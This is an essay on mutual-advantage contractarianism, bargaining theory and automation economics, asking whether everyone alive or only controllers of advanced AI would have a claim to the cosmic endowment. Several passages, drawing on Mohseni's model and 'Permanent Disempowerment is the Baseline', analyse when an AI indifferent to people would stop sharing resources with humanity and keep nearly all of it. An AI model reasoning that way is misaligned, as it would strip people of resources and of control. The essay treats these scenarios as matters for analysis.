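# Does Mutual-Advantage Reasoning Give Cosmic Resources to Everyone Alive, or Only to Those Who Control Advanced AI?

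## Mutual-advantage contractarianism and the claim of people alive now

Mutual-advantage contractarianism holds that principles of justice are the terms self-interested people would accept because each gains from cooperating. These people have their own aims and no particular concern for anyone else's. A farmer may want his neighbor's harvest, but he would rather give up stealing than live among thieves, and so would his neighbor. Both would therefore accept a rule against theft, which makes the rule just on this view.

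Philosophers distinguish mutual-advantage contractarianism from contractualism, which holds that principles must be justifiable to persons as equals, whatever their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces contractarianism to Thomas Hobbes and contractualism to Immanuel Kant. Among recent writers, it places David Gauthier and Jan Narveson in the Hobbesian tradition and John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon in the Kantian one. If a person has nothing to offer and no way to make trouble, contractualists ask whether that person could reasonably reject a proposed rule, while contractarians ask why anyone would bargain with them. Rawls has his contractors choose from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are and what they own, whereas Gauthier's contractors know both.

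A contractarian bargain starts from each party's fallback, which is what that party gets if no agreement is reached. Game theorists call this the disagreement point. Suppose one farmer working alone can grow three sacks of grain a year and another can grow five, but together they can grow twelve. Their fallbacks are three and five, so the surplus, meaning what they produce together beyond the sum of their fallbacks, is four sacks. Neither farmer will accept terms that leave him below his fallback, and how they split the four sacks is a question for bargaining theory. But neither has a reason to bargain unless there is a surplus to split or some damage to avoid.

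That requirement determines who can be a party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each party must be able to contribute to what society produces or at least to threaten to destabilize it, because everyone inside the agreement has to benefit from including everyone else. So each party needs leverage, which is the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party.

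David Hume objected long ago that the consent of our ancestors does not bind us. Most contractarians now treat the contract as a thought experiment about what rational people would accept, so nobody has to believe that such a meeting ever took place. But they must then choose when the imagined bargain happens, which is awkward because no historical fact can settle it and the parties may be much stronger or weaker at one moment than at another.

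### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier on who falls outside

In *The Leviathan*, Hobbes bases his argument on a rough equality of strength. Some people are stronger or quicker than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind, since prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so they compete, distrust one another and strike first. The result is a war of all against all, in which nothing can be unjust and each person owns only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life give everyone a reason to make peace under a common power.

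Hobbes's argument depends heavily on equality, because equality gives even the strongest man a reason to want peace. He offers it as an observation about human bodies and minds, not as a moral principle, and it could stop being true. He says that the reasonable course in the state of war is to master other people until one can see "no other power great enough to endanger him." For most of history, nobody could hope to hold that position for long. Someone who did reach it would no longer be motivated by fear and would need some other reason to bargain.

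Hume criticized social contract theory, but he supplied the best-known account of when justice applies. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and that it is useful only between the extremes of abundance and scarcity. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would invent property, just as nobody now divides up the air. In a shipwreck or a famine, people rightly take what keeps them alive. Hume also thinks justice depends on strength. If rational creatures lived among us but were so weak that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment", the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, he thinks, but we would owe them no justice, and they would hold their possessions only by our permission. *Hume on Resentment*, an essay on this passage, reads him as restricting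 true society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape the conventions from which duties of justice arise.

Hume goes on to say that animals are plainly in this position. He also says that Europeans' great superiority over the Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, and led Europeans to throw off justice and even humanity. He adds that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, though women commonly manage to break up the alliance against them. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. But on his own theory, their mistake was a factual one about how large the gap in power was. If the gap had been as wide as they supposed, their cruelty would still have been inhumane, but it would not have violated any duty of justice.

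Gauthier gave the view its fullest modern statement in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to show that morality is what rational, self-interested people would agree to. He accepts that this morality, which he calls "tied to mutuality", excludes animals, the unborn, and people whose disabilities from birth keep them from contributing.

Gauthier resists the conclusion that the living may use up the world. In a passage of the same book, quoted in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999), he points out that generations overlap, so each person deals with some who are older and some who are younger, and these dealings form a thread that runs into the farthest future. Rawls does not accept the conclusion either, as *Why we need future generations* (Corvino, 2022) notes. Gauthier is a source for the premise that people outside mutual benefit fall outside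 justice, but not for what follows here.

### The argument for people alive now

Critics usually cite these exclusions as a reason to reject contractarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the severely disabled, the global poor and animals among those the theory threatens to exclude, and reports that some philosophers find this completely unacceptable. One can also accept the exclusions and argue from them, which would matter most when deciding who has a claim to resources in space.

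The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is limited because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the future of humanity alongside advanced AI, cites an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The number depends on how fast spacecraft can travel, and other civilizations may have reached some of the galaxies first. Dividing 4 billion galaxies equally among the little over 8 billion people alive would give each person roughly half a galaxy.

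Questions of justice still arise for cosmic resources as a whole, because even these are scarce. If one party turns matter into computers, nobody else can use it, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that even a superintelligent AI cannot get around limits on matter and the speed of light. People who want very long lives or very large minds could use as much as they can get. Food and shelter may become plentiful enough that questions of justice about them lapse, as in Hume's land of plenty.

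The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work people now do. Present people are everyone alive when it happens, and future beings are people not yet born and digital minds not yet made. The argument runs as follows.

1. Claims of justice arise only among parties who can benefit or harm one another.
2. Future beings can neither benefit nor harm present people.
3. So future beings have no claims of justice against present people.
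4. So present people may divide the cosmic endowment among themselves, without setting any of it aside for future beings.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the philosophers discussed here defends it in this form, and those who come closest to stating it do so to criticize it. Arrhenius supplies the middle steps, that the present generation has nothing to gain from saving and that future generations cannot threaten earlier ones. He infers that contractarians would have to permit the living to run down resources whenever they benefited from doing so, and he calls justice between generations "an embarrassment for contractarians". Corvino presents nearly the same reasoning as the "non-reciprocity problem" and then tries to refute it. Both have in mind things like oil, soil, climate and public debt. The extension to other galaxies and digital minds is new. It raises the stakes considerably,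 because a generation that assigns title to every reachable galaxy settles who will own nearly everything, while one that burns the oil leaves its successors poorer.

The conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. It concerns only justice, so someone who accepts every step could still think, with Hume, that humanity requires us to be kind to whoever comes later. It also doesn't specify how much each person gets. "Present people may divide the endowment among themselves" is compatible with half a galaxy each or with one person taking all 4 billion. Reading an equal division into it requires a premise about the equal standing of persons, which belongs to contractualism. A contractarian has to derive the shares from the bargain.

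### The objection from bargaining power

The objection applies here. The controllers are the firms, states or individuals who can direct the most capable AI systems. Labor leverage is the leverage people have because others need their work. The power-tracking claim is the premise that a party's just share rises and falls with its bargaining power.

1. A party's just share rises and falls with its bargaining power.
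2. Most present people's bargaining power rests on labor leverage.
3. The AI transition ends the need for their labor, and so ends that leverage.
4. So most present people's just shares shrink toward nothing, and the controllers' shares grow toward the whole endowment.

Suppose the second of the two farmers gets a machine that lets him grow twelve sacks alone. His neighbor can still grow three, and the two now produce fifteen sacks whether or not they cooperate, so cooperation no longer creates a surplus. The neighbor is as hardworking as before and no poorer than he would have been on his own, but the farmer with the machine no longer has anything to gain from working with him.

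This argument is also a reconstruction, from more scattered sources. The power-tracking claim appears in print mostly as an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rawls's warning that a bargain with no constraints on its starting point may distribute goods "to each according to his threat advantage". It also describes a serious problem for contractarians, the implication that they have no reason to treat truly powerless persons as equals. Hume's weak creatures illustrate what happens to a person with no bargaining power. None of these texts contains the steps about labor and AI, which are predictions rather than philosophy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar outcome, in which humanity survives but keeps only a sliver of the endowment. The AIs take the rest, since they have no practical use for people. In the objection, human beings who can do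 without everyone else take it instead.

The objection applies to anyone who uses mutual advantage to exclude the unborn but expects equal treatment from the controllers of advanced AI, who need him no more than he needs the unborn. It is not an argument that the controllers deserve the galaxies. If the objection is right, most people alive should hesitate before endorsing the argument for excluding the unborn, because the controllers can use the same argument to exclude them.

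The objection depends less on the power-tracking claim than the numbered version suggests. The first argument already contains a test for having any claims at all, which is whether a party can benefit or harm the others. The power-tracking claim is about how large a share goes to those who pass. A contractarian could keep the test, drop the power-tracking claim and say that everyone who passes gets the same share. This would protect people whose leverage has shrunk, but not those who have lost it completely, since they would fail the test and be in the same position as the unborn.

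On Hume's account, displaced workers could form a perfectly just society among themselves and still have no claim on anything the controllers own. They could farm, trade and keep promises with one another, and a contractarian would say that they owed each other justice. But Hume describes the rules of justice as spreading from families to whole societies as people's dealings widen, and he thinks the rules lose their force just beyond where those dealings stop.

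The two groups differ greatly, however, because future beings do not exist yet and cannot do anything to anyone. Present people will be there during the AI transition, with votes, property and the ability to obstruct, and Hobbes thought that even the weakest people could be dangerous. A contractarian may be able to base much of the case for their claim on this power, even if it is small.

### Which steps are open to dispute

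Contractualists will reject the first premise of the argument for present people outright, while contractarians can ask whether it refers to what a party can do today or over a longer period. The premise that future beings can neither benefit nor harm us conflicts with Gauthier's thread of overlapping generations, and with Corvino's claim that the unborn already benefit us because firms invest now in the expectation of customers who do not yet exist. The last step moves from "future beings have no claim" to "present people may divide it all". Hobbes would ask who would enforce the division, since he recognizes no property without a common power.

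Many contractarians would qualify the power-tracking claim, which is the objection's philosophical premise. Gauthier's own proviso, that no one may better their own position by worsening another's, is meant to keep the gains of coercion out of the bargain. A contractarian could also place the bargain before the AI transition, while people can still bargain with their labor. The claim that ordinary people's power rests on their labor leaves out any power they have as voters, owners or rebels. The claim that AI will end the need for human work is a forecast. The conclusion also treats the controllers as a single party, but rival firms or states might each want allies, even among people they don't need as workers.

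## How bargaining power sets shares, and what automation does to them

Any split of the two farmers' four extra sacks that gives each farmer something leaves both better off, so mutual advantage alone doesn't determine which split is just. To settle that, a contractarian needs a rule for dividing the surplus. The same rule determines how much a party gains by growing stronger, which is what the power-tracking claim is about.

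### Nash, Kalai and Gauthier on dividing a surplus

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard rule in 1950. Each party's gain from a possible agreement is what it would receive minus its fallback, and Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. If one farmer takes all four extra sacks, the other gains nothing and the product is zero. A split of three and one gives a product of three, and an even split gives four. So each farmer gets two extra sacks, and the one with a fallback of three ends up with five while the one with a fallback of five ends up with seven.

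*Bargaining via Weber’s law* (2024) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the rule. Measuring a party's payoff in different units must not change the outcome. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. The parties must not pass up anything that would help one of them without hurting the other. Removing an agreement they would not have chosen must not change their choice. The conditions do not include need, desert or effort, and a party's circumstances affect its share only through its fallback and which agreements are possible.

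Payoffs are transferable when the parties can pass them to each other one for one, as with grain or money. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so with transferable payoffs Nash's solution always splits the surplus in half.

Nash's condition about identical positions leaves no room for one party to be more patient than the other, or a better negotiator. Ehud Kalai dropped it in 1977 and gave each party a weight. With weights p and 1 − p, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes

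(first party's gain)^p × (second party's gain)^(1 − p)

and when payoffs are transferable, the first party takes the fraction p of the surplus. A farmer with a weight of three quarters would get three of the four extra sacks. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the weighted rule to model a bargain between humanity and AI, and lets the weight stand for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit.

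"Bargaining power" in the power-tracking claim could therefore mean a good fallback or a large weight. Someone who thinks unequal weights are unfair and insists on splitting every surplus evenly still allows fallbacks to affect what people get.

Gauthier's own rule for the terms rational people would agree to is minimax relative concession. *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post on his book, presents it alongside constrained maximization, his theory of how cooperation between such people is possible at all. Under the rule, each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below its fallback. The claims add up to more than there is, so the parties have to concede something, and Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of the gain that party claimed. They settle where the largest such fraction is as small as possible. Each farmer claims all four sacks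 and has to give up half, so they again get two each. Nash's and Gauthier's rules always give the same split when there are two parties and payoffs are transferable.

Nash's and Gauthier's rules can give different results when one party has limited wants. Suppose two parties are dividing a surplus of 100, and one has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule still gives each party 50, because the limit only removes agreements they would not have chosen. Under Gauthier's rule, one party claims 100 and the other 50, each gives up a third of its claim, and they end with about 67 and 33. A person content with one solar system who bargains with someone who wants galaxies would therefore do worse under Gauthier's rule than under Nash's.

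Gauthier also limits what a party may claim. No one may claim surplus they did not help to produce, because the people who produced it would do better to leave such a claimant out. This limit can matter only when there are at least three parties, since neither of two parties can create any surplus without the other. Suppose the controllers and a group of engineers can create a surplus of 100 together, and everyone else's cooperation would add 2. The controllers and the engineers may each claim 102, while everyone else may claim only 2. The claims total 206 but the surplus is only 102, so each party gives up a little over half of its claim and everyone else ends up with about 1. Without the limit, each of the three parties could have claimed 102 and received 34, and the controllers and engineers would have left to split their 100 between themselves. So although Gauthier's proviso restricts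 what people can gain by threats, his theory still ties shares to contribution, and automation reduces what most people can contribute.

### Controllers and workers in four cases

Suppose now that the controllers bargain as one party and the workers as another, and that payoffs are transferable, so that Nash's and Gauthier's rules give the same answer. The numbers are invented and stand for what each group could produce in a year.

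In Case 1, before AI, the controllers would have 20 on their own and the workers would have 30. Together they produce 100, which leaves a surplus of 50. Each group takes 25 of it, so the controllers end up with 45 and the workers with 55.

In Case 2, AI can do nearly everything. The controllers would have 990 alone, the workers would still have 30, and together they produce 1,030. The surplus has shrunk to 10, so the controllers get 995 and the workers 35. The workers' share is 3.4 percent of the total, and they are poorer than in Case 1, although total output has grown tenfold.

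In Case 3, AI needs no human work. The two groups produce 1,020 in total whether they cooperate or not, so there is no surplus and the workers keep the 30 they could produce alone.

Case 4 is like Case 3, except that the controllers can cut the workers' fallback to 5, perhaps by force or by taking over the land they farm. The surplus is now 25, all of it from avoiding that damage. The workers get their new fallback plus half the surplus, or 17.5. They accept this agreement even though it leaves them worse off than if the two groups had never dealt with each other.

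| Case | Controllers alone | Workers alone | Together | Surplus | Controllers get | Workers get | Workers' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before AI | 20 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 55% |
| 2. AI nearly independent | 990 | 30 | 1,030 | 10 | 995 | 35 | 3.4% |
| 3. AI independent | 990 | 30 | 1,020 | 0 | 990 | 30 | 2.9% |
| 4. Controllers can cut the workers' fallback | 990 | 5 | 1,020 | 25 | 1,002.5 | 17.5 | 1.7% |

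In every case the workers receive the average of two amounts: what they would have alone, and what they add by joining the controllers, which is the joint total minus what the controllers would have alone. The workers therefore receive 55 in Case 1, the average of 30 and 80, but only 35 in Case 2, the average of 30 and 40. Their payoff fell because AI added 930 to what the two groups can produce together but 970 to what the controllers can produce alone.

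Bargaining harder would not have helped the workers much in Case 2. Even if they had taken the entire surplus, they would have had 40, or 3.9 percent of the total. In Case 1, they could have ended up anywhere between 30 and 80, depending on Kalai's weights. The weights hardly matter without a large surplus to divide. This makes the objection harder to escape, because it doesn't depend on controllers driving a hard bargain. Controllers who split every surplus in half would still keep 97 percent of the total.

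The result in Case 4 depends on how much the controllers would lose by carrying out the threat. If cutting the workers' fallback by 25 also made the controllers lose 25, the threat would gain them nothing, and the workers would keep 30. In general, the workers lose half of the amount by which the damage to them exceeds the damage to the controllers. Likewise, workers in Case 3 who could destroy 40 of the controllers' output without losing anything themselves would get 50 instead of 30. Whether a share won by threats is just is a separate question.

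A group's fallback for the cosmic endowment is whatever it could reach and use by itself. Controllers with machines that can build spacecraft and settle other galaxies might reach the whole endowment without help. Workers without such machines might have only their farms and workshops on Earth. The 990 would then become astronomically larger, while the 30 would stay the same.

### When exchange can leave both sides better off

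Mohseni's preprint gives a more general version of this mechanism. Its two parties are the human population and the AI population, meaning all the AI systems in use. They divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share x and AI getting the rest. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it, so his results are then about the controllers and everyone else.

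The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where e is about 2.718 and s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, as it would for people who have met their most urgent needs. Before AI, people held all the resources at a productivity of 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises their productivity. If it rises to 10, people reach the same 0.63 with a tenth of the resources, because ten times a tenth is one. In general they need a share of 1/s to live as well as they did before.

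An AI's independence is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people stopped cooperating. If the AI gives people a share x of the resources, they keep cooperating, and it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. If it gives them nothing, it has all the resources but works at the lower productivity. So an AI that doesn't care about people gains from dealing with them only if x is less than 1 minus its independence. People gain only if x is more than a tenth, so both can gain only if independence is below 0.9.

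At an independence of 0.8, AI can give up almost a fifth of the resources and still be better off, while people need a little over a tenth to keep their former standard of living. Any share in between benefits both sides. At 0.95, AI will give up a twentieth at most, which would leave people with a payoff of about 0.39, roughly 62 percent of what they had before AI. Mohseni also requires a minimum share to keep human labor, institutions and infrastructure going. If that minimum is larger than the share people need to keep their former standard of living, it becomes the lower limit instead.

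The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. Making an AI a thousand times as productive multiplies its gain from human cooperation by a thousand, but it multiplies the output lost with each unit of resources left to people by the same amount. A very powerful AI would therefore still have to share with human technicians if it couldn't run without them, while a much weaker AI that could run by itself would not.

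Mohseni counts people as better off only if they do better than they did before AI existed, which is a stricter test than doing better than their fallback. The workers in Case 2 lose by his test because exchange raises them from their fallback of 30 to only 35, and they had 55 before AI. A contractarian who cares only about gains over the fallback would still call that agreement mutually advantageous.

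Even when independence is low enough for an agreement to benefit both sides, people may not get a good one. In Mohseni's model, which uses Kalai's weights, an AI with nearly all the weight gives people only enough to keep them working or to match their fallback, whichever is more. He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62 percent of them, some agreement would have left both sides better off even if AI didn't care about people, but bargaining produced such an agreement in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In his illustrative path, people need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle work until independence reaches two thirds. But AI's weight grows along the path, so exchange stops working when independence is only about one third.

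People may also have leverage because they can harm AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this harm as a fraction of what AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity, and it adds to the share that AI will concede. People who need a tenth of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a twentieth of that output at an independence of 0.95, and more than a tenth at full independence. If the damage they can do stays the same while AI's output grows a hundredfold, that damage falls from a tenth of output to a thousandth. Mohseni does not call an arrangement that rests on this threat alone mutualism, since AI would do better without people, but Hobbes, who based peace on fear, might accept it.

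In the model, people who have lost both kinds of leverage keep their former standard of living only if AI cares about them or, where AI is a tool, if its controllers care about them. A contractarian can't say the controllers owe what they give out of care.

The condition for exchange can be derived in a few lines of algebra, so it is easy to check. The prediction that independence will keep rising as AI becomes more capable, which Mohseni states as an assumption, is more doubtful.

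### When someone else can supply the same thing

The four cases treat the workers as a single party, but real workers compete with one another. Mohseni shows how much they can lose by this. Suppose AI can buy something essential from either of two identical groups. Each group names a price, and AI buys from the cheaper one. If one group asks for more than its fallback, the other can undercut it and still gain, so the price falls until the group that makes the sale gets only its fallback. This happens however badly AI needs what they sell. If the controllers in Case 1 had needed only half of the workers, the two halves would have undercut each other, and the workers' total would have fallen from 55 toward 30.

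The result assumes that one group can supply everything AI needs. If AI needs every worker, nobody is left to undercut the others, and competition sets each worker's pay at what his labor adds to output. A union that controlled the whole supply could also hold out for more. Mohseni argues that being useful gives people no leverage when AI could get the same thing from somebody else.

This could split the population. In one example he computed, 5 percent of people control an input that AI depends on, such as computer chips. They keep their former standard of living, with no care from AI, until AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95 percent fall below theirs much earlier. At an independence of 0.5, AI would already have to give human welfare a weight of 0.81, and its own goal 0.19, to maintain their former standard of living. The gap comes from his assumptions that the 95 percent have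 less bargaining weight and lose more if talks fail. If they had the minority's values for both, they too would need no care from AI at 0.5. But if he is roughly right, the controllers may still need a few suppliers long after they stop needing most workers.

If several AIs, or their controllers, compete for human cooperation, they would push the human share up to 1 minus independence, where the winner gains nothing from the deal. Competition can't raise the share further because it doesn't make human help more useful to them. At an independence of 0.8, people would get a fifth of the resources, twice what they need to live as they did before. At 0.95, they would get a twentieth, half of what they need.

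### Comparative advantage and new tasks

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known argument that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than they are at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least other work. The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* accepts his argument and gives the example of a busy executive who could write her own emails. Every hour she spends on them is an hour away from more valuable work, so she is better off hiring an assistant even if he is slower.

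Suppose that in an hour AI can design ten circuits or write fifty letters, while a person can design one circuit or write twenty letters. AI is better at both, but it gives up a circuit for every five letters it writes, while a person gives up one for every twenty. So it makes sense for people to write the letters as long as there isn't enough AI to do everything.

The example also shows that the person's pay has a ceiling. AI can write the twenty letters a person writes in an hour in two fifths of an hour, and it could design four circuits in that time, so nobody will pay the person more than four circuits' worth for an hour of letter-writing. Now suppose AI improves until it writes 2,000 letters an hour but designs circuits no faster. An hour of human letter-writing is then worth at most a tenth of a circuit, and the person does better to design a circuit and earn one. He still has work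 to do because of comparative advantage, but he earns no more than he could have made without AI.

Smith's argument depends on AI being scarce, and Mohseni notes that Smith himself allows an exception for the case where more energy means more computing. It could then be profitable to let people starve and use their energy to run AI. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he complained that most readers thought he had predicted plentiful jobs, when he had said only that they were possible. Steve Newman had replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the argument rests on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in conditions far from those the argument was made for.

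Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what AI can produce, so AI's independence is below 1. It doesn't show that they add more than the share they need to live as well as before, or that AI couldn't buy the same help from someone else. In Case 2, the workers add 10 to what the two groups would produce apart, but they gain little from it.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered a different reason for optimism in 2018. They argued that new technology creates new tasks for people while taking over old ones. If new tasks keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reply that new jobs use the same basic abilities as old ones. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether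 to try again, all of which people did long before. An AI that had mastered those abilities could take the new jobs as soon as they appeared. This reply works only if the list of basic abilities is finite, which Korinek and Suh treat as an open question.

### Wages when AI can do every task

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a long agricultural age in which land was the scarce input and population growth kept pay near subsistence. Industrialization made labor scarce instead, and average pay rose to about twenty times what people need to survive. On this account, workers have had bargaining power for only a few centuries, and they could lose it if machines could replace them in every task.

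Korinek and Suh model how that might happen. They break all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain point in the ranking, which rises as technology advances. The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Early automation raises wages because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later automation leaves too few human-only tasks to occupy all the workers, and some start doing work that machines could do equally well. From then on, a worker earns only what the equivalent amount of machinery earns.

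Wages can switch suddenly from rising to falling. In one of their examples, there is ten times as much machinery as labor, measured by what each can do. Wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent. Workers whose pay is rising faster than ever could therefore be close to losing most of it, so rising wages during the AI transition would be poor evidence that workers' bargaining power will last.

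Whether wages ever fall depends on how difficult human tasks can get. If their difficulty has a maximum, as the brain's limited computing power suggests, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages can rise forever. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years when machines master every task within five. When machines quickly master a large group of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough machinery to make workers scarce again. People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough such jobs would keep labor scarce.

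*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches a similar result by assuming that AI becomes able to do all valuable work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, in that the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. A worker's pay then can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace him, just as nobody would pay the letter-writer more than AI's letters cost.

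Total output grows with computing while this limit on pay stays fixed, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and that total computing could one day reach 10^54. If so, all the people now alive would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the economy's computing, and their share of income could be no larger. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining general AI in economic terms and summarize his answer as growth separating from human labor.

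Some jobs would survive in this economy. Restrepo says that much of today's work may survive. This is a weaker claim than the one Fortune (2026) attributed to him, that AI won't take over most human work because most of it isn't important enough to replace. He explains that people keep some supplementary work because so many of them are available to do it that their pay stays too low to justify using computing power instead. A job that survives for this reason need not give the worker any leverage.

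*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI will be able to do everything. Suppose output requires both mental and physical work, combined in a formula that gives each a fixed percentage of income, and machines can never do one essential physical task. Labor then keeps the whole percentage for physical work, say 30 percent, forever, however much computing there is. In Mohseni's terms, AI's independence would be zero, since output would stop without people. But the percentage is fixed only because of the formula chosen, and labor's share can vary under other formulas. The argument also requires the task to be impossible for machines. If they could do it with a very large amount of computing, the growing supply would eventually be enough.

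Although labor's share falls toward zero in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below what they were before AI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much as a group. The workers in Case 3 are in the same position, keeping their 30 while the controllers' output grows. This minimum doesn't protect every worker, since some could lose while others gained. It also doesn't give workers any part of the growth, so it would be worth almost nothing as a claim on the cosmic endowment.

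Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone without AI must compete for them with AI's owners, and the guarantee no longer holds. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both and people would earn income from any land they own. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. When they add an input in fixed supply, wages eventually fall to what machinery earns, even if some tasks always remain for people, because the shortage limits investment in the machinery that would otherwise keep labor scarce. They suggest that in the long run this input may be matter and energy, which make up the cosmic endowment.

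## Who has leverage now, and who would count as controlling AI

US employers still needed a great deal of human labor in late 2026, though the objection predicts that AI will end that need. According to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), unemployment was down to 4 percent from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and in October there was slightly more than one vacancy for every unemployed person. However, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the unemployment rate fell partly because the workforce shrank as more people retired and the Trump administration cracked down on immigration.

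Building AI also takes human work. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025. The data-center boom was part of the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Spending on data-center construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. But building a data center takes far more people than running one, so much of this demand for workers could disappear once construction slows.

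Workers are nevertheless getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share, the percentage of business output that workers receive as compensation, at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall came before generative AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. If machines were already replacing workers on a historic scale, output per hour should be growing much faster.

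The labor share is also a poor guide to labor's leverage, because it measures what workers receive rather than what others would lose without them. In Case 1, before AI, the workers received 55 percent of the total, but the controllers could have produced only a fifth of it on their own. The labor share could fall a long way while AI still depended completely on human technicians, miners and electricians. The objection depends on how much an economy would produce if everyone stopped working, and no official statistic estimates that.

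### Young workers and recent graduates

The strongest evidence of lost leverage concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll processor ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models and divides them into fifths.

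Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

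Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work show no such pattern. Both facts matter for bargaining, partly because applicants who are never hired can't threaten to stop working, as employees can.

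Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. Exposed occupations were already diverging from the rest around the time of the pandemic. Controlling for how many workers in each occupation have been to college reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to about 9. The pattern is also stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

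One such survey, the Current Population Survey, is the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and it shows no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses its data for June, July and August 2026, because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. The paper also finds no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people outside the official count who say they want a job raises graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure shows no significant increase in 2026 either.

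Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in sales, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. Young workers may have lost leverage over software companies without losing it over employers in general.

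AI may not be the main cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence for this: graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how much remote work their occupations allow. But controlling for remote work only reduces the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found from 18 points to 15, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation.

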